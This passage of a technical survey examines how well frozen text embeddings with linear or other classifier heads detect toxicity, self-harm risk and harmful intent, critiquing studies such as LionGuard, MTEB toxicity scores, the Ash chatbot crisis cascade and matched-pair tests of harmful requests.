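A linear head can add up evidence from the numbers in an embedding, but it can't make the meaning of one number depend on another. Suppose one number is 1 for hostile wording and 0 for friendly wording, and another is 1 for sarcasm and 0 for sincerity. Sincere hostile wording and sarcastic friendly wording are both insults, but sarcastic hostile wording is banter.

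A linear head with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b flags both insults only if w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, and it clears a sincere friendly text only if b < 0. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since −b is positive, the head also flags the banter. A decision tree or a neural network can classify all four cases correctly.

The non-linear heads didn't beat the ridge head on BGE Large, though they should have if toxicity depended heavily on such combinations. A linear head that matches more complex ones is the best available sign of linear encoding, because a good linear score alone could still leave much of the embedding's information unused.

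In LionGuard 1 this sign is weaker than the table suggests, because the heads compared with the ridge head may have been poorly tuned. The search for settings chose an XGBoost head with only five trees. A neural network with a hidden layer can reproduce almost any linear head, so its lower score must come from its training and not from the embeddings. Foo and Khoo also report just 0.452 for LightGBM, another program that builds trees in sequence, apparently on the same BGE Large embeddings. With better settings, a non-linear head might have scored highest. AlDahoul and Zaki's Arabic results offer some independent support for linear heads, since logistic regression beat random forests on every encoder.

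A classifier head works only with the encoder it was trained on, so LionGuard 1 shows at most that these labels are linearly separable in BGE Large's embeddings of Singaporean forum comments. HateBERT's embeddings of the same comments had no direction that usefully separated the same labels.

### Controls for a claim of linear encoding

A linear head may score well on embeddings only because they record which words a text contains. To check this, an operator can train a second linear head on word counts, usually weighted by TF-IDF, which emphasizes words that are rare in the collection. If the word-count head does as well as the embedding head, the "toxic direction" in the embeddings may only track swear words.

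A classifier trained on word counts can catch nearly all toxic text, but it may also flag much of the harmless text. In *Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (2022), logistic regression on word counts caught 97% of toxic comments but also flagged 51% of non-toxic ones, while a fine-tuned BERT caught 96% and flagged 17%. Because this BERT was fine-tuned, the result doesn't show that a frozen encoder would have the same advantage. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) trained logistic regressions on both TF-IDF weights and GloVe vectors, but GloVe assigns one fixed vector to each word and is not a sentence encoder.

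An operator can test the experiment itself by shuffling the training labels, retraining the head and scoring it against the real test labels. PR-AUC should then fall to about the base rate. In LionGuard 1, this would show whether HateBERT's PR-AUC of 0.065 on hateful text was a real signal or an artefact of the calculation.

The third control is a comparison with non-linear heads, preferably well-tuned ones. Foo and Khoo report only this one of the three. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, call their test of frozen encoders "linear probing", but their head has a hidden layer. Their results therefore show what a small network can recover from embeddings, but not whether a linear head could do the same.

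If an embedding direction learned from one dataset also detects toxic text in another, it is less likely to be specific to the first. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025) trained two linear heads on embeddings of online comments and tested them on chat from the game Dota 2. Their AUCs were 0.900 and 0.882, but the better head caught only 61% of the toxic messages at its threshold.

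### Scores on the MTEB benchmark

MTEB, the benchmark that MMTEB extends to more languages, includes toxicity among its classification tasks. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* explains that the benchmark feeds embeddings into a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, and measures how well the classifier separates the categories. The encoder stays frozen. The table gives accuracy on ToxicConversations, the main English toxicity task.

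| Encoder | Year reported | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 2022 | 65.4 |
| BERT | 2022 | 70.0 |
| SimCSE, trained on labelled sentence pairs | 2022 | 72.0 |
| Mistral, last token | 2025 | 78.1 |
| Mistral, mean of tokens | 2025 | 81.1 |
| Mistral, embedding refined in several steps | 2025 | 84.1 |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | 2026 | 91.0 |

*MTEB* (2022), which introduced the benchmark, reported the 2022 scores, and *Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages* (2025) reported the Mistral scores. With Qwen instead of Mistral, the same three methods scored 73.5, 76.0 and 87.0. How an encoder turns a language model's output into an embedding can therefore change the score by more than ten points.

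Averaging GloVe vectors ignores word order, so its score of 65.4 is a rough word-level baseline. EmbeddingGemma 2 scores nearly 26 points higher, which suggests that recent encoders capture information about toxicity beyond vocabulary. Some of the field's improvement may instead come from models being trained on this dataset, as NV-Embed was.

Accuracy is a poor guide to a monitor's performance when toxic text is rare. Scores also depend on the instruction placed before each text. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) argues that this dependence undermines comparisons between encoders. It lists a BGE encoder whose default instruction is written for web search, even when the task is to classify film reviews.

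Schechter Vera and colleagues report that EmbeddingGemma 2 scored much lower on two toxicity tasks in other languages, with 28.4 for toxic tweets in Brazilian Portuguese and 11.6 for Korean hate speech. A text in these tasks can have several labels at once, which makes them harder than a yes/no decision, so the scores aren't comparable with the English score of 91.0. They still show that a high English score doesn't predict how well the encoder can sort types of abuse in another language.

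Cheremetiev and colleagues compared frozen encoders with fine-tuned classifiers on the same two datasets. SBIC is a set of social media posts labelled for offensiveness, and the Implicit Hate Corpus contains tweets from American extremist accounts. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hate and for everything else, out of 100.

| Encoder | SBIC, frozen | SBIC, fine-tuned | Implicit hate, frozen | Implicit hate, fine-tuned |
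|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 80.9 | 86.7 | 72.8 | 79.6 |
| Stella | 85.7 | 86.8 | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Jasper | 85.4 | 86.9 | 78.3 | 81.7 |
| NV-Embed | 85.6 | 87.0 | 79.8 | 81.2 |

Fine-tuning added less than two points for NV-Embed and about six or seven for E5, the smallest of the four encoders. The best earlier fine-tuned classifiers in the comparison scored 88.9 on SBIC and 80.6 on implicit hate. An operator with a strong encoder therefore loses little by keeping it frozen, at least on text from the same source as the training data. But NV-Embed, the stronger encoder, is also much larger, with seven billion parameters to E5's 560 million.

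### The "toxic subspace" of 2021

An early attempt to locate toxicity in embeddings worked by removing it. Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021), in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace in Language Model Embeddings*, started with toxic sentences and used a classifier to mask the most toxic word, then the next, until the predicted probability of toxicity fell below 0.25. They embedded each sentence with and without its toxic words, using frozen BERT, and subtracted one embedding from the other. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most, then gave them candidate directions for toxicity. They chose seven and subtracted from each embedding e its part along them:

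e′ = e − Σ (e·vₖ)vₖ,

where v₁ to v₇ are the chosen directions, each of length one.

Before the removal, a linear classifier on the BERT embeddings correctly classified 77% to 87% of texts in three collections, each with 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless texts. Afterwards it flagged almost nothing. On Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, it had flagged 834 toxic texts and 300 harmless ones, and both counts fell to 0. Accuracy dropped to 50% because the classifier labeled every text harmless and half of them were. Removing directions found in one collection had much the same effect on the other two.

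Wang and colleagues concluded that BERT's embeddings contain a low-dimensional toxic subspace. However, subtracting part of every embedding can push all the classifier's scores below the threshold while toxic texts still score higher than harmless ones. One of their results suggests that such shifts happened. On Wikipedia comments, removing just the fifth direction barely changed the embeddings but made the classifier flag 1,978 texts, nearly the whole set, so that direction can't have been the source of the toxicity.

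The study is good evidence that a linear classifier can detect obvious toxicity in the embeddings of a general language model. The task was made easier by keeping only toxic examples that a classifier scored above 0.8. The study doesn't establish that the toxicity lies in seven directions, because it didn't retrain the classifier after removing them to see whether it could still find toxic texts, or remove seven random directions to see how much damage any removal does. It also used BERT, which lacks the contrastive training of modern sentence encoders, so the results may not apply to them.

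### Implicit hate

Implicit hate disparages a group without slurs or openly abusive words, for example through sarcasm or coded terms. Cheremetiev and colleagues trained a classification head on frozen NV-Embed embeddings using the Implicit Hate Corpus. It correctly classified 83.8% of tweets from the same corpus, compared with about 71% for a classifier that never flags anything. The embeddings therefore contain usable information about implicit hate.

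Training on offensive posts in general wasn't enough to detect implicit hate. The same kind of head, trained on the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), correctly classified only 64.5% of the tweets in the implicit-hate dataset, which is worse than flagging nothing. An operator who wants to catch implicit hate needs examples of it in the training data.

Some of the tweets that their models missed depend on background knowledge. In one, the writer says that a man is ranting because the "alt-lite" has collapsed, and that events are vindicating the alt-right on nationalism. A reader who doesn't know what the alt-right is would struggle to judge this tweet. LionGuard 1 has a similar weakness. Foo and Khoo's list of errors includes a comment calling Malaysian residents leeches, which LionGuard 1 failed to flag but OpenAI's moderation service and the guard model LlamaGuard caught. The list also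 includes an insult built on "ceca", a local slur for Indian nationals, which LionGuard 1 caught but LlamaGuard and both OpenAI's and Google's moderation services missed.

### Mentions of identity groups

A head can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of hate if hateful training texts mention that group more often than harmless ones do. In a linear head, the part of the embedding that reflects the group then raises the score of every text about it, including a student's essay on the history of Islam.

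Cheremetiev and colleagues found that their NV-Embed classifier tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people and to clear hateful ones about the American right. They also tested it on the same insult with different targets. The predicted probability of hate for "… are stupid" was 0.69 for Jews, 0.68 for Muslims, 0.65 for Black people, 0.53 for white people and 0.41 for "they". Changing "white people" to "Jews" roughly doubles the predicted odds of hate, from 1.13 to 2.23. A monitor with a threshold of 0.6 would flag the insult about Jews but not the one about white people.

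Those sentences are all hostile, so they show that the target affects the score, but they don't show how often the classifier flags harmless mentions of a group. An operator could measure that by swapping the names of different groups into harmless sentences and comparing the false positive rates.

Balancing the training data is one remedy. For their masking step, Wang and colleagues used a classifier whose developers had balanced mentions of protected groups across toxic and harmless comments. A school could do the same by adding ordinary messages about religion, ethnicity and sexuality to its training data.

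### Quoted slurs, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech

The embeddings of some texts that aren't abusive may lie close to those of real abuse, because the wording and subject are nearly the same. For example, a student who reports abuse may quote it word for word. Other students use a slur about themselves, or repeat part of a hateful message when they answer it.

The labels may not make the distinction either. LionGuard 1's "toxic" category includes the use of slurs, with no exception for quotation. Singaporeans also call themselves "sinkies", a derogatory word for Singaporeans. An operator has to decide how to label such cases before any head can learn the difference.

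Functional tests check these abilities one at a time with short, purpose-written sentences. MTEB's MultiHate task appears to come from one of these tests, Multilingual HateCheck, which includes counter-speech and harmless uses of slurs. Schechter Vera and colleagues report that EmbeddingGemma 2 scores 57.6 on this task, where random guessing would score about 50. The model scores 91.0 on ToxicConversations, but some of the difference may be due to language, since MultiHate isn't limited to English. The single MultiHate score doesn't show which kinds of sentence caused the errors. A school that expects students to report abuse by quoting it would need to test those messages separately.

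## How well embeddings detect self-harm

The label "self-harm" can refer to at least four different things, and a monitor that detects one of them well may be nearly useless for another.

| Target | Example message | What the label depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Text about suicide | "My essay is about how newspapers report suicide." | The subject |
| Expressed ideation | "I don't want to be alive any more." | The thoughts the writer describes as their own |
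| Request for methods | "What would be the surest way?" | The help the writer wants |
| Clinical risk | "Help me write a card for my cousin. I'm giving him my guitar." | The writer's condition and what they do later |

Text about suicide should be the easiest to detect, because encoder training draws texts on the same subject together and the essay message names its subject. To detect expressed ideation, the head also has to distinguish the writer's own wish to die from that of a friend or a fictional character. The request for methods doesn't mention suicide, so its meaning depends on earlier messages. The message about the guitar looks like any other message about a present, so a monitor that had learned only to recognize the subject of suicide would miss it, though it would flag the essay. Giving away possessions can be a sign of preparation for suicide, but the guitar message would worry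 only someone who knew that the student was in despair.

### Text about suicide

A linear head can find mentions of suicide with few training examples. *Transforming Sensitive Documents into Quantitative Data* (2025) used embeddings of 1,536 numbers to find document summaries that referred to suicide attempts or ideation. A logistic regression head trained on 550 labelled summaries reached a PR-AUC of 0.8 in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. The head had nearly three weights for every labelled summary, so it depended on the usual penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

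LionGuard 1's self-harm category is also largely about subject matter. It covers content that promotes or depicts self-harm, including eating disorders. The ridge head on BGE Large scored a PR-AUC of 0.507, compared with 0.472 for boosted trees and 0.286 for the neural network. Foo and Khoo report 0.488 for OpenAI's moderation API and 0.370 for LlamaGuard. Only 0.06% of the texts are positive, so random guessing would score about 0.0006.

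LionGuard 1's lead over OpenAI is weak evidence that it detects self-harm better, because the test set probably contains only about 12 self-harm texts. PR-AUC is roughly the precision at each harmful text's rank, averaged over those texts, so each of 12 texts contributes up to 0.08 to the score, about four times the lead of 0.019. The scores also need checking for errors, because HateBERT got 0.079 on self-harm, more than a hundred times the base rate, which is as odd as its score for hateful text.

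All three crowdworkers agreed about self-harm on 95.5% of texts, far more often than about toxicity. Nearly all the texts had nothing to do with self-harm, and people easily agree about unrelated text, so the high agreement doesn't show that self-harm is easy to recognise.

### Two datasets with different ideas of self-harm

A study of activation probes shows how much the score can depend on the dataset. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, trained linear probes on the activations of four small language models. They used 400 social media posts from the X-Sensitive dataset and 600 from SH-Detection, with half of each set labelled as self-harm. The table gives the AUC at each model's best layer.

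| Model | X-Sensitive | SH-Detection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.703 | 0.923 | 0.220 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.808 | 0.952 | 0.144 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.804 | 0.972 | 0.168 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.817 | 0.969 | 0.152 |

The paper reports a gap of 0.12 to 0.17, but its scores give a gap of 0.14 to 0.22. In both ranges, scores varied more between datasets than between models. Each dataset had its own probes, so this wasn't a held-out-source test. These results are for activations, and the gap might be larger or smaller for sentence embeddings.

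Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros attribute the gap to differences in labelling and content, such as more figurative language in X-Sensitive. Their list of errors suggests that X-Sensitive's self-harm label also mixes two targets, the subject of self-harm and the writer's own distress. The self-harm posts that the probes missed included news, legal matters and references to pop culture. The false alarms included awareness campaigns and descriptions of someone else's crisis, which are also about self-harm but have the opposite label. A probe would therefore get some of these posts wrong whether it detected only the subject or only the writer's own distress.

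### When the forum serves as the label

Much of the research on suicidal ideation uses posts from Reddit. *Leveraging Reddit for Suicidal Ideation Detection* (Yeskuatov, Chua and Foo, 2022) reviewed 26 such studies. Three labeled posts solely by forum, treating every post from r/SuicideWatch, a support forum, as suicidal and every post from general forums as not suicidal. One dataset labeled this way contains 116,037 posts from r/SuicideWatch and the same number from r/Teenagers.

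For yes/no detection on Reddit, the review reports 94.2% accuracy for a neural network on sentence embeddings and 95.2% for a model based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Another study used a fine-tuned BERT to sort users into levels of suicide risk, and its macro F1 was only 0.477. Accuracy on two classes and macro F1 on several aren't directly comparable, but forum labels do make the yes/no task easier.

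Suppose that 80 of 100 r/SuicideWatch posts express ideation, the other 20 offer support or worry about a friend, and none of 100 r/Teenagers posts express ideation. A classifier head that recognises only the forum would flag every r/SuicideWatch post and clear every r/Teenagers post. It would be 100% accurate against the forum labels, but against what the posts say, its accuracy would be 90% and its precision 80%, because it would flag all 20 harmless posts about suicide. Such posts do exist, since four psychiatrists who labelled 500 Reddit users for another dataset had "supportive" as one of their five categories.

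The harmless half of the data also has a gap. It consists of ordinary posts by teenagers, probably few of them from people who are miserable but not suicidal, and a school's monitor will process writing from many such students. An operator who reuses a Reddit collection should have people label a sample and add harmless posts from the same support forum.

### Expressed ideation in real conversations

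Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, studied an embedding-based detector in daily use in Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Slingshot AI makes Ash and employs four of the paper's six authors. The detector is a cascade in which an embedding-based model tuned for high recall screens the user's messages and a slower language model checks the ones it flags. If the second model confirms the risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources.

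The cascade reads only the user's text and has no access to the chatbot's answers or internal state. An outside operator could therefore copy the design, although the chatbot's maker runs this one.

The audit covered 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A separate language model, the judge, assessed each conversation four times for suicidal ideation or self-harm. Psychologists reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but the cascade had not. A review required only one flag from the judge in September, but three in December.

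| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also flagged by the cascade | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as missed by the cascade | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources from Ash | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The paper doesn't report the cascade's recall, but its figures give an upper limit among the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. The cascade caught 456 of them. Psychologists reviewed the 344 it missed and found no ideation or self-harm in 264, which leaves 80 genuine cases. They didn't review the 456 that the cascade caught. If all 456 were genuine, the cascade caught 456 of 536 genuine cases, or 85%. Any false alarms among the 456 would lower that figure.

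A random sample suggests lower recall. Clinicians read 600 of the conversations without seeing the flags and found ideation or self-harm in six. At that rate, the full 20,000 would contain about 200 such conversations. The cascade missed at least 80, so its recall would be at most about 60%. This estimate is very rough because it is based on six cases. The 95% interval for the total runs from about 70 to 430, so recall could be as high as 80% or far below 60%.

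These misses could come from either stage. If the embedding model caught 95% of genuine cases and the language model confirmed 90% of those, the cascade would catch 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. An operator who copies the design should log the decisions of both stages, because a lower threshold or a better head would reduce the embedding model's misses but not the language model's.

The cascade's false positive rate is also unknown, because clinicians didn't systematically check its alerts. The paper's abstract reports a sensitivity (recall) of 100% and a specificity (the share of harmless conversations cleared) of 99.2%, but these figures are for the judge, not the whole cascade. The recall figure is based on six cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. Five of the judge's 11 flags in the random sample were false.

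The chatbot, Ash, offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations that the cascade missed. The audit doesn't show how many of Ash's failures the cascade caught.

### A crisis filter without embeddings

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis filter from the health company Verily. The filter is a GPT-type language model with a detailed prompt, not a head on frozen embeddings, so its scores can be compared with those of embedding monitors but aren't evidence of how well such monitors work. Nelson and colleagues compared the filter with OpenAI's moderation model and Nvidia's NeMo guard model on two sets of messages, using clinicians' labels as the reference.

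| Filter | Recall, Verily messages | False positive rate, Verily messages | Recall, Nvidia messages | False positive rate, Nvidia messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 0.8% | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| OpenAI | 41.9% | 0.1% | 88.2% | 10.1% |
| Nvidia | 75.9% | 24.4% | 90.7% | 11.4% |

Verily's own test was easy in some respects. Language models wrote its 1,800 messages, and 91% of the crisis messages state the danger outright. The harmless ones are about topics such as appointments, insurance and diet, so a filter could do well just by recognising the topic. The 794 messages from Nvidia's collection all relate to mental health, and Verily's false positive rate on them was 14.1%, compared with 0.8% on its own test. If 2% of messages were crises, precision would fall from 72% to 12%.

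OpenAI's recall of 41.9% on the Verily messages covers more than self-harm. The messages also involve abuse, neglect, psychosis and other crises, some of which OpenAI's categories don't include. Nvidia's filter may have an advantage on the Nvidia messages because its training data included some of them.

A fair comparison would require training a classifier head on frozen embeddings and running it on the same messages. Nelson and colleagues didn't do this. I expect the Nvidia messages would be the more informative test, because messages in both classes are about the same subject.

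### Requests for methods

Neither Foo and Khoo nor Stamatis and colleagues report a separate score for detecting requests for methods. A monitor could do well on their self-harm labels and still miss most of these requests, especially short follow-up questions that don't mention suicide.

Stamatis and colleagues used a set of 30 questions that could help fill this gap. Clinicians had rated the risk of each question from very low to very high. They rated questions about national statistics very low and questions about how to make an attempt succeed very high. One question with a low rating asks where to buy an everyday object and doesn't mention suicide.

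Stamatis and colleagues asked chatbots these questions to see how directly they would answer. An operator could instead run the monitor on the questions and check whether its scores rise with the clinicians' ratings. If the question about annual deaths scores as high as a request for a method, the monitor is mostly detecting the topic. Thirty questions are too few to estimate recall, but enough to reveal such a fault.

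### A person's clinical risk

In *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Lho, Park and colleagues tried to detect a person's condition from their writing. They used records of psychiatric patients aged 18 to 39 at a hospital in Seoul who had taken a test with 50 unfinished sentences about themselves, their families, gender and relationships.

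The suicide analysis included 882 patients. Lho and colleagues classified 412 of them as high-risk for scoring at least 15 out of 38 on a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts in the past week. The cutoff comes from Korean research, since the questionnaire's developers never validated one. The label is therefore based on each patient's own report of suicidal thoughts, not on a clinician's judgement or a later suicide attempt.

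The team joined each patient's answers on one theme into a single text and embedded it with three OpenAI encoders. They trained four heads on 80% of the patients and tested them on the remaining 20%, about 177 people in the suicide analysis. One head was a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. The table shows the AUC for answers about the self, which gave the best results.

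| Head | Depression, 3-large | Suicide, 3-large | Suicide, 3-small | Suicide, ada-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.758 | 0.715 | 0.637 | 0.636 |
| Support vector machine | 0.736 | 0.711 | 0.633 | 0.619 |
| Boosted trees | 0.841 | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.736 |
| Neural network | 0.802 | 0.739 | 0.695 | 0.701 |

With text-embedding-3-large, the 95% interval for logistic regression's AUC runs from 0.625 to 0.787, so the test is too small to show which head was best for suicide risk. Logistic regression clearly did better with text-embedding-3-large than with the older ada-002, but boosted trees did just as well with ada-002.

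GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, scored 0.731 without examples and 0.723 with four. These scores are close to those of the embeddings but not directly comparable, because Lho and colleagues tested GPT-4o on all 882 patients and the heads on only the held-out fifth.

GPT-4o also answered only yes or no. For such answers, AUC is the average of recall and the share of low-risk patients correctly cleared, so a graded score might have given a higher AUC. GPT-4o classified 73% of patients correctly, compared with 65% for logistic regression and 66% for the neural network on text-embedding-3-large. Current language models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so the study can't show how embeddings compare with them.

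For depression, boosted trees scored 0.083 higher than logistic regression, although their 95% intervals overlap. In LionGuard 1, by contrast, the linear head performed about as well as the others. Signs of depression may depend on combinations of features that a linear head can't represent. Or logistic regression may have overfit, because it had to learn 3,072 weights from about 850 patients. A stronger penalty on large weights might have narrowed the gap.

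It's hard to say how well these results would carry over to a school. Even the low-risk patients averaged 62 on a depression scale where 60 marks moderate depression, so the heads had to separate very distressed people from less distressed ones. Students differ more from each other, which should make the task easier. But the patients were answering prompts designed to bring out their feelings, while students mostly ask a chatbot about other things.

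Predicting suicide deaths is even harder. Levy, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, used the clinical notes of 4,584 US veterans who died by suicide and 22,657 who were alive on the matching dates. They embedded the notes with three frozen encoders trained on medical text, scored each note with boosted trees and averaged each patient's scores. The best AUC from text alone was 0.644. Adding data such as age, diagnoses and prescriptions raised the best AUC to 0.748.

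The study's design partly explains the low scores. Levy and colleagues matched each veteran who died with controls who had a similar risk score from the veterans' health service, so the text had to add information that the score missed. The encoders were also relatives of BERT rather than modern sentence encoders. Clinicians wrote the notes, and a patient's own messages might reveal more or less. Embeddings still did better than word counts in seven of nine comparisons, so they captured some information beyond vocabulary.

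The systematic review *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* lists results that differ in a similar way. A system tested on posts labelled for suicidal ideation had an AUC of 0.944. A study that used an early type of contextual embedding to estimate the suicide risk of 1,002 users reported AUCs between 0.621 and 0.746.

Better encoders can't fully close this gap, because many people at risk never express suicidal thoughts. Yeskuatov and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 71 studies on people who died by suicide. Among those outside psychiatric care, nearly 80% had not disclosed suicidal thoughts when asked. Some people may tell a chatbot what they wouldn't tell a doctor, but a monitor can only flag what they type. A school shouldn't treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a student is safe.

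### Slang and emoji

Some people replace the word "suicide" with slang or code, such as "unalive". Nelson and colleagues included slang or masked language in 8.6% of their crisis messages, or about 77 of 900. Verily's filter missed only nine crisis messages in all, so it caught at least 68 of these 77, or 88%. This is a good result, but it shows only that one language model can recognize slang written by another.

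A frozen encoder can't learn new slang after its release. The head can still learn to flag a new term if the encoder gives messages that contain it similar embeddings, but the operator has to find and label examples first. A high overall score can hide such gaps. Low, Mair and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text Psychometrics* that a classifier for eating problems can score well while missing the word "anorexia" if that word is rare in the test set. They propose a separate test on a list of typical expressions. A school could do this with its students' slang by putting each term into several short sentences and measuring recall for each term.

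An emoji alone is a weak warning sign. In the Verily data, 15.7% of crisis messages contained emoji or similar symbols, compared with 11.3% of other messages. But an emoji can change the meaning of the words around it, so deleting it may remove the only sign of danger. Yeskuatov and colleagues found that two Reddit studies deleted emoji before training, while another converted them to text. For a frozen encoder, the safest choice is to keep emoji and test both versions.

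### Negation

"I would never hurt myself" and "I want to hurt myself" share a topic and most of their words. Training on contradictory sentence pairs teaches an encoder to place the embeddings of two such sentences far apart, but training on web search rewards this less.

Some methods are especially prone to this mistake, including construct-text similarity, which Low and colleagues describe. It needs no training labels. It embeds phrases related to a topic, compares them with each phrase in a message and keeps the highest similarity. It can match "tries to take one's life" with "suicide attempt", which a list of exact words would miss. But in "I have never thought about suicide", the last words alone could produce a high score. Low and colleagues note that the method doesn't learn cues from context.

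Cleaning the text can also remove negation. Seven of the Reddit studies removed stop words, which are very common words assumed to carry little meaning. Standard stop-word lists often include "not", so "I do not want to die" can become "want die". Removing stop words made some sense for word counts, but an operator shouldn't do it before using a modern encoder.

A monitor that can detect negation still needs a rule for handling denials of intent. Stamatis and colleagues instructed their judge to treat statements such as "I would never actually do it" as strongly protective, unless the person was making plans, acting in ways that contradicted the denial or getting rapidly worse. Their instructions also included the caveat that denial can coexist with genuine risk. Under these instructions, the judge would usually not flag someone who thinks about death but firmly denies any intention to act.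 A clinic that wants to identify such people would have to label their messages as ideation, then test the monitor's classifier head on pairs of sentences that differ only in the denial.

### Risk that builds over many messages

A conversation can become alarming even if no single message is. The judge's instructions in the Ash study describe a progression from "things are hard" to "I can't cope" to "I want out", followed by references to death. A monitor that scores messages one at a time may score each of the early ones too low to flag.

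Suppose that 2% of conversations involve a person at risk, and that a calibrated head gives each of four messages a 6% probability of risk. Each message multiplies the odds of risk by about 3.1, the ratio of 0.06/0.94 to 0.02/0.98. If the four messages were independent evidence, the odds would rise from 0.020 to about 1.95, a probability of 66%. The true figure would be lower because messages from one conversation reveal overlapping information. But a monitor that applied a 50% threshold to each message separately would never raise an alert, however many such messages arrived.

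Earlier messages can also change what later ones mean. One Ash user made up a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and colours stood for levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in this code, the cascade didn't react. The chatbot, which had access to the earlier conversation, decoded the messages and offered crisis resources. An embedding of the later messages alone couldn't have captured what the symbols meant. A window of messages would have helped only if it included the user's explanation of the code.

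Some warning signs lie in the pattern of a conversation. Low and colleagues studied text conversations with crisis counsellors to see which ones ended with a call to the emergency services. The signs of imminent risk included mentions of lethal means, the police, depressed mood and anxiety, as well as the person writing more than the counsellor. An embedding of a single message can't capture how much each side wrote, but an operator could calculate this separately and give it to the head as an extra input.

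The Ash app has a simple form of memory. After a confirmed alert, it monitors the chatbot's answers more closely for up to five turns. An independent monitor could similarly lower its threshold for a student's next few messages after an alert, so that a weaker sign would still reach a counsellor.

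## Whether embeddings capture harmful intent

A self-harm monitor looks for signs of how someone feels, while a monitor for harmful requests, such as help with a fraud, has to work out what the writer wants. Researchers usually call this intent. Ahmed and colleagues write that their encoder works well because it captures a prompt's main intent. But "intent" can mean the type of request, the action the text asks for or the writer's motive, and embeddings handle these very differently.

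Embeddings are well suited to identifying the request type, which is the kind of help a message asks for, because request types usually differ in subject. A bank's chatbot might use the request type to send "I've lost my card" and "Someone took my wallet" to the same department. But success at this task is only weak evidence that embeddings capture harm, because a request to write an email is the same type whether the email is a thank-you note or a scam.

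The requested action is what someone would help with by doing what the text asks. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) defines a request as harmful if fulfilling it would materially enable, facilitate or carry out harm, so dangerous vocabulary alone doesn't make a request harmful. For example, adapting a malicious program for unauthorised use is harmful under this definition, but analysing the same program during an authorised investigation isn't.

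The motive behind a request is often missing from the text. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot how thieves open a certain bike lock, and ten of them plan to steal a bike. If they all word the question identically, every message gets the same embedding and the same score. A monitor can either flag all 1,000, with a precision of 1%, or flag none and miss all ten. A better encoder wouldn't help, and neither would a language model given the same text.

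Some messages reveal a motive. "My ex has blocked me, so how do I find her new address?" is more worrying than a bare question about finding addresses. But people can lie about their reasons, and a text classifier can't check whether someone who claims to be a nurse is one.

Schwarz writes the correct label as a function of three things:

H = h(T, I, C),

where T is the text, I is the writer's intent and C is the context, such as the person's role and authorisation. A monitor that reads only the text has T and whatever T reveals about the other two. The operator may know more. A clinic can tell whether a question about lethal doses came from a pharmacist's account or a patient's, and could give the monitor that fact as an extra input.

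Questions like the one about the bike lock are called dual-use because the answer serves both legitimate and harmful ends. The operator has to decide how to label them before training, and the right label may depend on who the users are.

### The matched-pair test

A monitor that reads only text should still be able to recognise the requested action. Ordinary test sets are a poor measure of this, because a classifier head can often score well on them by recognising only the topic.

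A matched-pair test removes most of this shortcut by pairing each harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic and in similar wording. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a study of how language models refuse requests, gives the example of a request for a plan to embezzle money from an employer, paired with a request for a plan to handle the employer's money honestly.

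Suppose a probe's score depends mostly on how dangerous the topic is, and the harmful action adds just one point.

| Topic | Harmful request | Legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 8 | 7 |
| Fraud | 5 | 4 |
| Exam cheating | 2 | 1 |

The probe ranks the harmful request above its partner in every pair, but no single threshold separates all the harmful requests from the legitimate ones. A threshold of 7.5 flags none of the legitimate requests but misses two of the three harmful ones. A threshold of 1.5 catches all the harmful requests but flags two of the three legitimate ones. A threshold of 4.5 misses one harmful request and flags one legitimate one.

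AUC also compares requests from different pairs. The harmful request has the higher score in six of the nine possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.67. Adding 97 recipe requests, all scoring zero, to the legitimate ones raises the AUC to 0.99, because the harmful requests now score higher in 297 of 300 comparisons. The probe is still no better at telling fraud from fraud prevention. A monitor can therefore have a high AUC on a broad test set and fail on every dangerous topic.

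### The Entanglement Wall

Schwarz ran the matched-pair test on activation probes, not on a sentence encoder. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled each one, accepting 450. The main set, Twin-70, has 70 pairs. Schwarz used three other sets, of 120, 217 and 43 pairs, to check the result.

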